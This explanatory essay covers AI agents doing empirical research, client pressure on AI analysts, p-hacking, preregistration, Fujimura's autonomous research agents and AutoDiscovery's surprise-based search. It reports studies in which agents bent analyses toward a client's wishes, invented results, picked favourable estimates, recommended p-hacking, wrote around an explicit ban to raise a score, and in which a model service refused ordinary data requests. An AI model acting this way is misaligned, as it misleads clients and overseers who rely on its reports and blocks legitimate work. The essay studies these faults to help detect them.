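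A newer system, built by Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, shows the same limit. It takes a topic, often one line long, and lets Claude choose the question. *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026) presents five of the system's papers as unverified experiments. One studies 182 US counties that got their first data center between 2001 and 2024, and finds no detectable change in household electricity prices over the next six years. It leaves some points open, including how much power each data center uses, which public records don't contain.

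An energy regulator could probably get those figures from the companies. Public bodies often hold, or can demand, the data that agents lack, and they would gain most by supplying it and setting the question themselves. They should also forbid the agent to change the question without their permission. Furman prints each request word for word next to the paper it produced. Public bodies should do the same, partly because a request can hint at the answer the client wants.

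The Zurich lab publishes every paper, which leaves readers to choose among the results. Some policies that had no effect will seem to have one by chance, like the flukes among Kosmos's many analyses. A minister could quote whichever result was most convenient, but anyone could look up the rest.

Given the error rates found so far, the papers are best used to decide which policies to examine more closely. An agency could have AI agents evaluate a hundred local programs, then ask its own economists to redo the five or ten evaluations whose results might change a decision. The economists should also evaluate some programs that the AI agents skipped for lack of data, or the agency will keep learning about the policies that were already easiest to study.

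## AI analysts that are told which result the client wants

A client can hint at the answer it wants or ask for it outright. A mayor who halved the city's bus fares, for example, would like to hear that ridership rose. If the mayor can persuade the analyst to reach that conclusion, it hardly matters who chose the question. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether AI analysts could be swayed this way by giving them the same data with different instructions.

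### How a search turns up a result

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices that a question and a dataset leave open to the analyst. In the bus study, the analyst could count trips or passengers, start in March or in May, compare absolute or percentage growth, and keep or drop the route with the new campus. Those four choices allow 16 versions of the study, most of them defensible. Human analysts often disagree for this reason. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a project in which 29 teams used the same data to study whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

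P-hacking means trying such versions until one gives a statistically significant result, and then reporting that one. By the usual standard, a result is significant if data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. Suppose the fare cut did nothing, and the analyst runs 20 independent tests. Each has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false "significant" effect is:

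1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) had eleven language models analyze experiments from which the researchers had removed any effect. Each model tried ten versions of the analysis and saw the result of each. Ten independent tests would give at least one false positive 40% of the time, but different analyses of one dataset overlap, so the risk grows more slowly. The models reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, still about double the 5% they should have had. Nobody had told them which answer to find. Luo and colleagues' audit of The AI Scientist found a similar fault. The system chose experiments by their test results without being prompted to.

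### Asking for support

Bertran and colleagues added the client's wishes to the AI analysts' instructions. They used the soccer data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US election surveys on television news and political views. Four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) each analyzed the data under five different instructions. The first was neutral, the second called the hypothesis implausible, and the third called it plausible. The fourth and fifth both asked for the most favorable analysis the agent could defend, but the fifth was much more forceful.

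Across 4,946 runs, asking the AI analysts to support the hypothesis affected their conclusions much more than calling it plausible rather than implausible, which made only a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the most forceful instruction than under the skeptical one for the election surveys, and 66 points higher for the programming trial.

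An AI auditor then read the full transcripts and rejected runs with invalid methods or invented results. It rejected 23% of the neutral runs and 57% of those under the most forceful instruction. Removing these runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, so some steered analyses passed a reviewer that had seen every step. A client who receives only the report is less able to judge the analysis, especially since the most forceful instruction also told the agents not to mention the exercise in their reports.

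Steering can also happen after the analysis, in the wording of the conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (with GPT-5.5), each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Under a neutral instruction, 10% of Claude Code's runs concluded that it does. When the instruction asked for findings that supported the hypothesis, 90% did, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule for deciding whether its estimates supported the hypothesis, such as a requirement that four out of six be negative and significant.

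When Claude Code wasn't told which result the client wanted, it produced an average of 53 estimates per run. About a fifth were negative and significant, so a typical run had around ten that could be quoted to support a favorable story. Rerunning the code would reproduce every number but wouldn't show whether the estimates had been quoted selectively. To check that, a reader would have to compare the conclusion with the full set of estimates.

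The same instruction had little effect on Codex, according to an earlier draft by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*. When the prompt instead gave the agents anti-immigration views, both changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. By contrast, the views of human researchers who had worked on the same data were associated with their conclusions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also found that agents with different personas explored different analyses. This evidence suggests that a client who only mentions an opinion has less influence than one who asks for a result.

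### When agents refuse

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues gave two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect (*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*). According to Balani and Panda (2026) in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the agents rejected direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when the researchers presented a search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many versions of the analysis and produced inflated results. The inflation was greatest where the study design left the most choices open. The agents seem to have judged the requests more by their wording than by the analysis they called for.

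Balani and Panda also tested requests for bad news. They gave a model summaries of four made-up studies and asked it to explain the results, 30 times for each combination of study and instruction. The table gives the share of responses in which an AI judge found the factual conclusion wrong.

| What the study's data supported | Neutral request | Look hard for positive signs | Look only for weaknesses |
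|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with ample data | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 100% | 70% |

When asked for positive signs, the model rarely reported a false success. Even the 100% in the last row consists mostly of responses that stated too confidently that there was no effect. But when asked for weaknesses, the model doubted nearly every real effect, for reasons such as the sample size. A new mayor who wanted to scrap the cheap fares might therefore get more help than the one who introduced them. This is only one test with one summary per row, and the instruction to look only for weaknesses almost guaranteed a one-sided answer. Still, the results suggest that researchers who test only for flattery will miss cases where a model wrongly doubts real effects.

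The positive request also changed the tone, which a busy official may remember better than the numbers. For the study with ample data and no effect, every response still reached the correct conclusion, but 90% described it more favorably or unfavorably than the data warranted.

### Pressure at work

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from a company whose staff use an agent to help run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. The staff want their new versions to win. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that in some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing data from unfavorable days. Some staff asked it whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. An analyst's time used to limit such searches, but an agent can run another comparison in moments. The company now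 audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or dates, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results.

The account doesn't give the share of sessions affected, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) provides a clear counterexample from accounting, in which no model gave in significantly when an audit client asked for a lower estimate. Some models did change their estimates, but mostly when someone inside the audit firm challenged them, and they became more cautious. When the researchers offered a career inducement, most models escalated the matter instead of yielding.

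That experiment applied only mild pressure, on a single task. Still, the paper's explanation is plausible: the models behaved alike where the profession's norms were explicit, and differently where the norms left room for judgment. Auditors have clear rules about clients who want a different number, but no such rule settles whether a bus study should start in March or May, so a client could more easily influence that choice.

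### Why agreement among runs proves little

A client might guard against this by running the analysis many times and trusting the result that most runs agree on. Serafin Grundl's comparison of AI systems and human economists shows both the appeal and the weakness of this idea. In the comparison, as described in RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), three AI systems and 146 human teams estimated how eligibility for DACA, a US program that lets some immigrants who arrived as children stay and work, affected full-time employment. In the first task they could design their own study. The second prescribed the research design, and the third also supplied cleaned data and a tight framework.

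The AI systems' estimates were close to the human median, with fewer extremes, but repeated runs of the same model still produced different estimates, sometimes with opposite signs. When the task prescribed the framework, the AI estimates clustered closely.

Three AI models then reviewed the same 300 groups of submissions, each containing one from a human team and one from each AI system. According to the paper, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, all three produced the same average ranking, from best to worst: Codex with GPT-5.4, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the human researchers. Two of the reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, were judging their own work. Opus 4.6 ranked both versions of Codex above itself, so favoritism toward their own work can't explain the ranking, but a shared preference for AI writing might. Nobody knows the true effect of DACA, so the reviewers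 could only judge how well each analysis was done.

Agreement is reassuring only if the analysts make different mistakes, because averaging removes errors that vary from run to run but not errors that all runs share. Suppose the fare cut in the bus study really added 500 trips a day. If a model habitually overlooks the new campus, a hundred runs will cluster around 900, and another hundred won't bring the estimate any closer to 500.

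In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a large stock fund. On whether trading volume had grown, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of this spread came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Sonnet and Opus tended to choose different measures, so a client who used only one of them could easily mistake the effect of that tendency for a solid finding.

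Letting the agents discuss their work doesn't help much either. The spread of results hardly changed when AI reviewers commented on the analyses. It shrank dramatically after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. In trial runs where the agents weren't isolated from each other, some found and copied the others' output.

A dishonest client can also order repeated runs and choose the report it prefers. In the immigration study, one in ten neutral runs of Claude Code supported the hypothesis. At that rate, a client who ordered 20 runs would have an 88% chance of getting at least one supportive report without asking for that result.

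### A search that leaves a record

Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepts that agents will try many versions of an analysis and wants to make that search visible. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin 2026) describes a procedure in which the researcher writes the instructions and a program that scores each attempt. The agent may edit only the analysis file and may not touch the scoring program or its data. It proposes a change, runs the scoring program, and keeps the change only if the score improves. A log records every attempt, including failures and crashes. After the search, the researcher tests the winning version once on data that the agent never had.

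Shin tried this on forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The task was to combine the predictions of 23 forecasters into one. A simple average is surprisingly hard to beat, because giving better forecasters more weight requires estimating the weights from limited data. Three separate searches made 661 attempts in all. The searches used data up to 2016, and Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only afterwards. The table compares the winning methods' forecast errors with those of the simple average.

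| Search | Attempts | Error during the search | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three methods looked good until the final test, when one did worse than the average and the other two lost more than half of their advantage. Those two methods' remaining gains could be luck, since neither was statistically significant over only 36 quarters, some of which the pandemic distorted. Without the test, a client would have had no reason to doubt the method that did worse than the average.

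The log also shows that the agents drifted from their task. They were told to find a better way to tune one existing method and not to combine it with others. As progress slowed, all three searches moved towards new or blended methods. This happened partly because the instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" if the agent got stuck, and partly because a ban written in ordinary language is weak when breaking it can raise the score.

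Shin acknowledges that a language model's training may have included information about the later period, even if the data are absent from its files. The procedure also doesn't correct the statistical uncertainty for the search. Later data can be used to score a forecast but not an estimate of a policy's effect, because they won't show how many people would have ridden the buses at the old fare. A policy evaluation would need another score, and a client who chose it could build in the preferred answer.

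### Plans, full reports and who must require them

The older remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. There is good evidence that this order matters for AI too. In the experiments with no real effect, fixing each version of the analysis before the next batch of data arrived cut the false positive rate to between 5.4% and 7.9%. When the researchers instead reran the same versions on all the data and picked the most significant, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

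The plan has to be written before the analysis, though, and that is hard to verify when the data or model is public. A client could run the analysis privately and then register the version that gave the result it wanted. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this for studies that rely on a language model's output by having researchers register a plan for a model that isn't out yet. The bus study could similarly register a plan for next spring's ticket records. Somebody also has to compare the report with the plan. In the immigration study, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 estimates per run, but it produced 53.

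Reporting all the runs deals with selection more directly. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the range of results from different defensible analyses, along with the exact prompts. Gao and Xiao show that this is affordable, with a system that cost tens of dollars per study when they applied it to ten published studies. One agent lists the possible versions of a published analysis, a second rules out the invalid ones before anyone sees an estimate, a third runs the rest, and a fourth checks the work. The effect usually kept its original direction, but the share of valid versions in which the main conclusion also stayed statistically significant ranged from 0% to 78% across studies. These figures depend on the statistical tests the system chose, which were sometimes stricter than the original ones, but they are a reminder that human researchers report fragile findings too.

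In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) worry that agents will produce selectively supported claims faster than ever, and call for experiments designed to challenge those claims. This is sensible if the challenge is a new test that the claims could pass or fail. Merely telling another agent to attack the report would be risky, given how readily Balani and Panda's model reasoned its way into rejecting a real effect.

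In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) warns against treating preregistration or robustness checks as sufficient proof of good science. A city evaluating a fare cut could register its plan, follow it exactly and publish every run, and still have picked a comparison that favored the cut from the start.

A client that wants a flattering result has no reason to adopt any of these rules, and can get around any that it administers itself. With Shin's procedure, it could run three searches and hand over only the log of the second. The supplier could keep a complete record, but it has a reason to please the client because it wants the next contract. The company with the A/B tests, by contrast, had its own reason to check on its staff, because it loses money when they launch changes that don't work.

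The city council or a public auditor would have that role in the bus study. Either could require the transport department to register the plan before the supplier gets the ticket records, and to hand over every prompt and run before the supplier gets paid. Journals can set similar conditions for academics. A company's private study may never reach a journal, but a regulator can refuse to accept it as evidence without the full record.

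## Letting the AI choose the question: two experiments

Most tests of whether a client can steer an AI analyst start from a question the researchers wrote. Two projects let the system choose the question but still guide its choice. Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University in Japan sets the research area in a sentence or two of instructions. AutoDiscovery, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, takes a dataset from its user and uses a score to choose its questions.

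### Four agents and a laptop

Fujimura built the system from ordinary coding agents and written instructions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, published in October 2026, describes runs in which a person approves the instructions, enters the key for a paid model service and takes no further part. Four agents do the rest:

| Agent | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Management agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | Starts the run, restarts it after interruptions and passes on the review |
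| Research agent | GPT-6.1 Sol | Forms the question, does the study and writes the paper |
| Critic | GPT-6 Astra | Comments once on the five leading questions |
| Reviewer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reruns the study from its records and reviews the draft |

The research agent works on a laptop and has 12 hours to produce a draft, then two more to respond to the review. The management agent gives it no advice on the research. The reviewer's model comes from a different company than the research agent's, so the two are less likely to miss the same mistake. The critic offers less protection, since OpenAI made both the critic's model and the research agent's.

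### From new technologies to a question

The research agent follows a written procedure of about 2,400 words. It first writes down the three questions that come up most readily. These remain candidates, but the agent may score them no higher than 2 out of 5 for being non-obvious. It then lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, and describes what each can do without using its name. For each capability, it looks for people outside computer science who could now make a judgment they couldn't make before. For example, a model that transcribes rare languages might let a city find out how well its emergency line serves immigrants. The agent writes at least 12 questions this way, and no single technology or field may supply more than a third of them.

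Each question then goes through six checks:

1. Does the study need the new technology, or is the technology only decoration?
2. Has anyone already applied the technology, or an existing method, to this problem?
3. Does the main result simply follow from definitions, or from the way the data came about?
4. If the study relies on an AI's judgments, can the agent compare them with public data that contain the right answers?
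5. Can the agent actually use the technology or its published outputs?
6. For each possible answer, which decision would change, and in which direction?

The agent revises or drops a question that fails one of the first four checks, and drops one that fails either of the last two. It searches for earlier work on the best five questions, briefly tries out the best three, and scores every question from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. After receiving the critic's feedback, it picks the question with the highest total score for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

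The agent applies the checks itself, and nothing enforces them. In one run, it kept a question about temperature forecasts even though it had noted that someone could have studied the mathematics before 2024.

### Thirteen development runs

Before the main test, Fujimura ran the system 13 times, revising the instructions along the way and sorting the candidate questions by subject. Six of the runs show how the subjects moved:

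| Run | Model | Research area in the instructions | Candidate questions | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Sol | None | 2 of 2 on mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, with problems of the "AI era" welcome | 9 of 16 on AI or tools for it | Unnoticed errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for future AI research agents as readers | 16 of 19 on AI behavior or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
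| 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science, for people in the field as readers | 11 of 15 on computer systems | Ranking in document retrieval |
| 11 | GPT-6.1 Sol | No field, but a hint about societal problems | 14 of 15 on society | Monitoring of PFAS in drinking water |
| 13 | Claude Opus 5.5 | The same hint, starting from new technologies | 15 of 15 on society | Machine translation of Japan's new weather warnings |

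When the field was set to computer science, the agent mostly stayed with computer systems and AI tools. It chose caches, which keep data ready for reuse, in two runs and document retrieval in another. In the tenth run, seven of its 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. The instructions limited the agent's storage and computing time, and it seems to have taken its topics from those limits.

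For the eleventh run, Fujimura removed the field and added one sentence inviting research on societal problems with open data. Fourteen of the 15 candidates then concerned society, compared with none of the 30 in the two previous runs, which used the same model and environment. The agent chose to study how to monitor PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water.

The readers named in the instructions may also have affected the choice of topic. When Fujimura described them as future AI research agents, Claude wrote most of its questions about language models and research practice. When Fujimura changed them to researchers and practitioners, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote no questions on those subjects, though it had written four in its previous run. Someone could easily edit such a line without realizing that it might affect the topic.

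These comparisons were not controlled, because Fujimura often changed the model or other instructions at the same time. The version with the hint about society also told the agent not to take topics from its resource limits, and named the people working on the problem as its readers. Only the first run had neither a field nor the hint, and it also used a different model and had no procedure for choosing questions. A jump from none of 30 to 14 of 15 is hard to attribute to chance, but a proper test would change one sentence of the instructions at a time and repeat each version many times.

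An AI also influenced those sentences. After each development run, the management agent assessed the results, and its assessments contributed to the next version of the instructions. Fujimura kept the final decision on the area by approving every version, but some of the ideas for changing it may have come from Claude.

Naming a subject seems to work better than asking for originality. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas from five idea-generating systems running on five models. All five systems were told to produce novel ideas, but within a research area their ideas were 7.5% less spread out in meaning than papers by people. They also stayed closer to the papers they started from than later human work did. Agent Laboratory, whose instructions call for ideas "unlike anything seen before", moved furthest from its starting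 papers, but its ideas were also the most alike. The systems differ in more than their instructions, and four of the five models were fairly small, so this only hints at the effect of such an instruction.

### Five runs with nothing held back

Fujimura then froze the instructions and reported every run, whereas The AI Scientist's team had picked which papers to submit. In all five runs, the research agent formed a question, completed the study and revised its paper after the review. Each draft took 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work. Nobody gave the agent research advice. Apart from the critique and the review, it received only fixed messages telling it to resume after an interruption.

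The agent wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, most often the environment (17), disasters and water (14), and food and agriculture (12). None was about AI, but four of the five studies it chose used satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarize a year of satellite observations of a patch of land.

| Subject | Main result |
|---|---|
| Using embeddings to detect yearly gains and losses of tree cover | The proposed corrections brought no consistent improvement |
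| Estimating from published forecasts for single places how likely several are to get too hot together | The forecasts leave a wide range, but one extra summary figure narrows it |
| Estimating changes in the diversity of Swiss crops | Revisiting the same places reduced the error, but predicting no change did better still |
| Mapping small wetlands from limited training data | Embeddings found more of them than ordinary images in the planned test, but not reliably elsewhere |
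| Matching wetlands that have similar water patterns | The agent could not establish that embeddings help |

The first and last results are negative or null, and the Swiss result offers little support for its method. So the agent did at least submit disappointing findings, as its instructions required.

The agent kept returning to the same few technologies, although its instructions forbade it to read earlier runs. Its list included AlphaEarth (a source of satellite embeddings) and the weather model GenCast in all five runs, and AlphaFold 3 and the forecasting model Chronos in four. Google DeepMind developed three of these four technologies. The company had no part in the experiment, but it influenced what the agent studied by publishing AlphaEarth's data in a convenient form.

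Closed resources had the opposite effect, much as missing public records do for APE. In the last run, the agent dropped the second-highest-scoring question, whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because it could not get the software's model.

The only departure from the original plan is that the five runs include a pilot that was not supposed to count. Fujimura had preregistered five runs after the pilot but, after seeing the results of three, decided to count the pilot and skip the fifth. The instructions, models and settings had not changed, and the paper reports the decision as a deviation. It is still a weakness, because Fujimura already knew what the pilot had found, but the effect here is small. Without the pilot, three of the four studies used embeddings and one had a null result.

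### What the critic and the reviewer changed

The critic raised 119 points over the five runs, and the research agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. None changed which question the agent chose, partly because the rules barred the agent from keeping or rejecting a question based on the critic's rankings or suggestions for new topics.

The critic did affect the design of the studies. In the Swiss study, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its estimates with the same computer-classified map, so errors in the map would have affected both steps. After the critique, it switched to farmers' crop declarations. But the reviewer later found that the agent was using the same database both as the truth and as the labels for checking it, so the switch had only partly solved the problem.

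The reviewer reproduced the numbers in every draft and made 40 criticisms, all of which the agent accepted at least in part. The most serious concerned the study that matched wetlands. As a control, the agent had scrambled the embeddings so that they carried no useful information, and the scrambled versions changed the results as much as the real ones. The agent still presented the embeddings' contribution in the abstract, ignoring a rule it had set itself before seeing the results. In another draft, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results.

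Publishing every paper therefore doesn't prevent selection within a paper. The reviewer caught these cases because it had the plans, code and results. Luo and colleagues also found that having these materials helps detect such faults. The reviewer did not check the revised versions.

Two other AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then reviewed each final paper twice without seeing the code or data. Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions. Muse gave the same rating in three of its ten reviews and a borderline rating in the other seven. Overall scores averaged 5.4 out of 10 from Gemini and 4.1 from Muse, and neither clearly recommended any paper for the main program of a leading conference.

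Both reviewers gave low marks for generality, and Muse also gave low marks for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The agent had chosen its questions for novelty, generality and unpredictability, so its own scores seem a poor guide to those qualities.

Even these marks may be too high. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared one-page research proposals written by people and by AI systems. Human reviewers scored the two groups almost identically, but two AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals about one point higher on a five-point scale. Fujimura's reviewers could have the same preference, but they assessed no human-written papers, so the experiment can't show whether they do. Fujimura plans an evaluation by people. Claude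 Opus 5.5, as the management agent, also drafted the paper about the experiment, though Fujimura decided its claims and reviewed the text.

### AutoDiscovery: surprise as a score

Fujimura's agent reads a description of the area and then looks for data, whereas AutoDiscovery starts with the data. Its user uploads a dataset, describes it and sets the number of hypotheses to test, and the system does the rest. One agent proposes an experiment, another predicts its outcome, and others write the code, run it and check the work. The system uses the results to choose where to look next.

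*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) bases that decision on Bayesian surprise, the change in a model's belief after it is given the data. To estimate belief, the system prompts a language model many times to judge whether a hypothesis is true and takes the share of yes answers. It then gives the model the results of the analysis and repeats the process.

Suppose the system asks n times before and n times after, and gets a yes answers the first time and b the second. The average belief before and after, and the change, are:

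before = (1 + a) / (2 + n)

after = (1 + a + b) / (2 + 2n)

surprise = |after − before|

The extra 1 and 2 represent one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, so a belief starts at 0.5 when there are no answers. The second formula keeps the earlier answers, so new evidence adjusts the old belief instead of replacing it.

In the example of the city that halved some of its bus fares, one hypothesis is that ridership rose more on Sundays than on weekdays. Before receiving the analysis, the model answers yes 7 times out of 30, for a belief of 8/32, or 0.25. After receiving it, the model answers yes 29 times out of 30. The belief rises to 37/62, or about 0.60, and the surprise is 0.35. Another hypothesis is that ridership rose at all. If the yes answers go from 28 to 30, the belief rises only from 0.91 to 0.95, a surprise of about 0.05. The system would therefore follow up the Sunday result, although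 the city council may care more about the overall one.

The original version used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(after ‖ before), to measure the distance between the full probability distributions. It counted a result as surprising only if the average belief crossed 0.5. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues switched to a simpler measure, the change in average belief. They also replaced the yes-or-no answers with five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored from 0 to 1.

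The researchers keep the earlier belief in the calculation because language models tend to drop it. Without any data, GPT-4o was almost certain that health is a strong predictor of lifespan (0.96). When the researchers gave it 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, about what it would be with no earlier belief. The formula gives 0.74. The new version also lets researchers choose how much weight the data get relative to the earlier belief, and a higher weight produces bigger surprises from the same evidence.

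### Searching a tree of hypotheses

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, with each new one branching off from an earlier one. To choose a branch, the original version combines the branch's record of surprises with a bonus for having tested it less:

value = average surprise + C × √(2 ln N / m)

Here m is the number of tests in the branch, N is the number in the larger branch it belongs to, and C sets the size of the bonus. In the average, each test counts as 1 if it produced a surprise and 0 if it didn't.

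Suppose the system has run ten tests on weekend travel, four of them surprising, and two on bad weather, neither surprising. With C at 1, weekend travel has a value of 0.40 + 0.70, or about 1.10, and bad weather has a value of 0 + 1.58. The system tries weather again because it has tested weather only twice. If the next three weather tests also bring no surprises, weather's value falls to 1.04, weekend travel's rises to 1.14, and the system returns to weekend travel.

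The model then proposes a hypothesis based on all the earlier experiments in that branch. The system tests it, calculates the surprise and updates the values of the nodes above it in the tree. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and programs that play Go use it too.

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and the behavioral sciences, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler search methods, and did best on 17 of the datasets. This shows that the search is good at raising its own score. The advantage depends on the model. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, AutoDiscovery did no better than a search that always followed the most surprising branch.

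### Did people share the surprise?

For a test outside the model, three people rated each of more than 500 hypotheses from four datasets. The researchers had generated the hypotheses using four different scores. One was Bayesian surprise, and the other three came from asking a model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

| Score that guided the search | People surprised | Interest, as people rated it (0 to 1) | Usefulness, as people rated it (0 to 1) |
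|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The gap in surprise is large, and it supports the central idea that a model's change of belief is more informative than its opinion of a hypothesis. The 67% figure warrants caution, however. The raters are described as domain experts, but they were recruited through the survey platform Prolific and were required to have a master's degree or PhD in mathematics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences. Many of the datasets come from economics and behavioral science, which are not among those fields. The median rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses.

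People in the survey rated how likely they thought each hypothesis was, not whether a result had surprised them. The researchers presumably counted a surprise when the data disagreed with the rating. The shares were 64%, 66% and 62% for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the data. The headline figure of 67% is higher than all three, so it must come from combining the ratings in some way other than an ordinary average.

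People did not find the surprising hypotheses any more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. That may be right, but the results could also mean that surprise doesn't lead to more valuable questions. Usefulness matters more than surprise to a client who has a decision to make.

### Whose expectations the score contains

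The expectations come from the language model, so they reflect what people wrote about most often in its training data. A fact that every fish biologist knows can score as surprising if few people have written about it. A result that would surprise specialists may score nothing if the model has no firm expectation either way and the analysis is only suggestive. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's surprise is only a proxy for novelty to people, and suggest adding evidence from the literature.

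Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) presents surprise as a way to stop open-ended systems from wandering at random or inheriting biases from their training data. But the post also explains that the starting beliefs come from the model's knowledge of the world, so the training data still shape the agenda by determining what counts as unexpected.

This gives the model's supplier some influence over the questions. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, the system found more surprises in the same datasets. The supplier can also block questions. In a few cases, OpenAI's service rejected requests involving data on race or gender, and the researchers suspect that overcautious safety training was the cause. An economist studying discrimination in mortgage lending would lose questions that way, even though nobody had decided they were unimportant.

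Many of the surprises are also cases where the model expected a pattern and the data didn't support it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model's belief moved from true to false more often than from false to true. But a small dataset will often fail to show a pattern that really exists. The council might then conclude that the fare cut surprisingly did nothing for night workers, when the ticket records contained too few of them to show an effect.

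Chance patterns cause the opposite error, and a system that tests 500 hypotheses on one dataset will find some. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes an old problem in research on artificial curiosity. A program rewarded for failing to predict what it sees can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. Rewarding changes in belief works better, since static teaches the program nothing. But a fluke in the ticket records can change the model's belief just as a real effect would, and the system will then spend more of its budget on that branch.

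### Surprises that earlier results had given away

The original system also assessed each hypothesis without accounting for earlier results. If the first test showed that ridership rose most on Sundays, a later hypothesis that it rose more on weekends than on weekdays could still count as surprising.

In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its starting belief. The number of surprises fell by a net 37%, from about 85 to 53 per 200 hypotheses. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but the earlier results also misled the model about other hypotheses, which created new surprises.

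Experts in neuroscience and social science found the same fault less often. They judged that earlier findings had substantially implied 21 (28%) of 76 hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had scored as surprising. The original count of discoveries was therefore too high, whether the true share is a quarter or a third.

Basing the reward on the updated beliefs barely changed the number of real surprises the system found. The number rose by 31% when the researchers had the system skip hypotheses that earlier results had already made much more or less likely, remove duplicates, and prefer hypotheses unlike those it had tested. Removing duplicates accounted for much of the gain. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the new rules could also suppress hypotheses worth revisiting.

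### What researchers did with it

Ai2 opened AutoDiscovery to outside researchers in February 2026 and gave each new user 1,000 free hypotheses, later reduced to 500. By the end of May, the system had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses. The score guides the search together with input from users, who can describe the context in ordinary language or paste in earlier findings.

The best-documented result comes from Sanchaita Hazra, an economist at the University of Utah. According to Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026), Hazra was studying how academics edit abstracts written by people and by AI. The system found that academics with doctorates edited the AI-written abstracts much more than those with lower degrees, a pattern Hazra had not been looking for. Hazra confirmed the result independently and published it in a peer-reviewed paper. Hazra had earlier written a paper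 with several of AutoDiscovery's developers and so was not an outside tester, but the example does show the tool raising a question that its user had missed.

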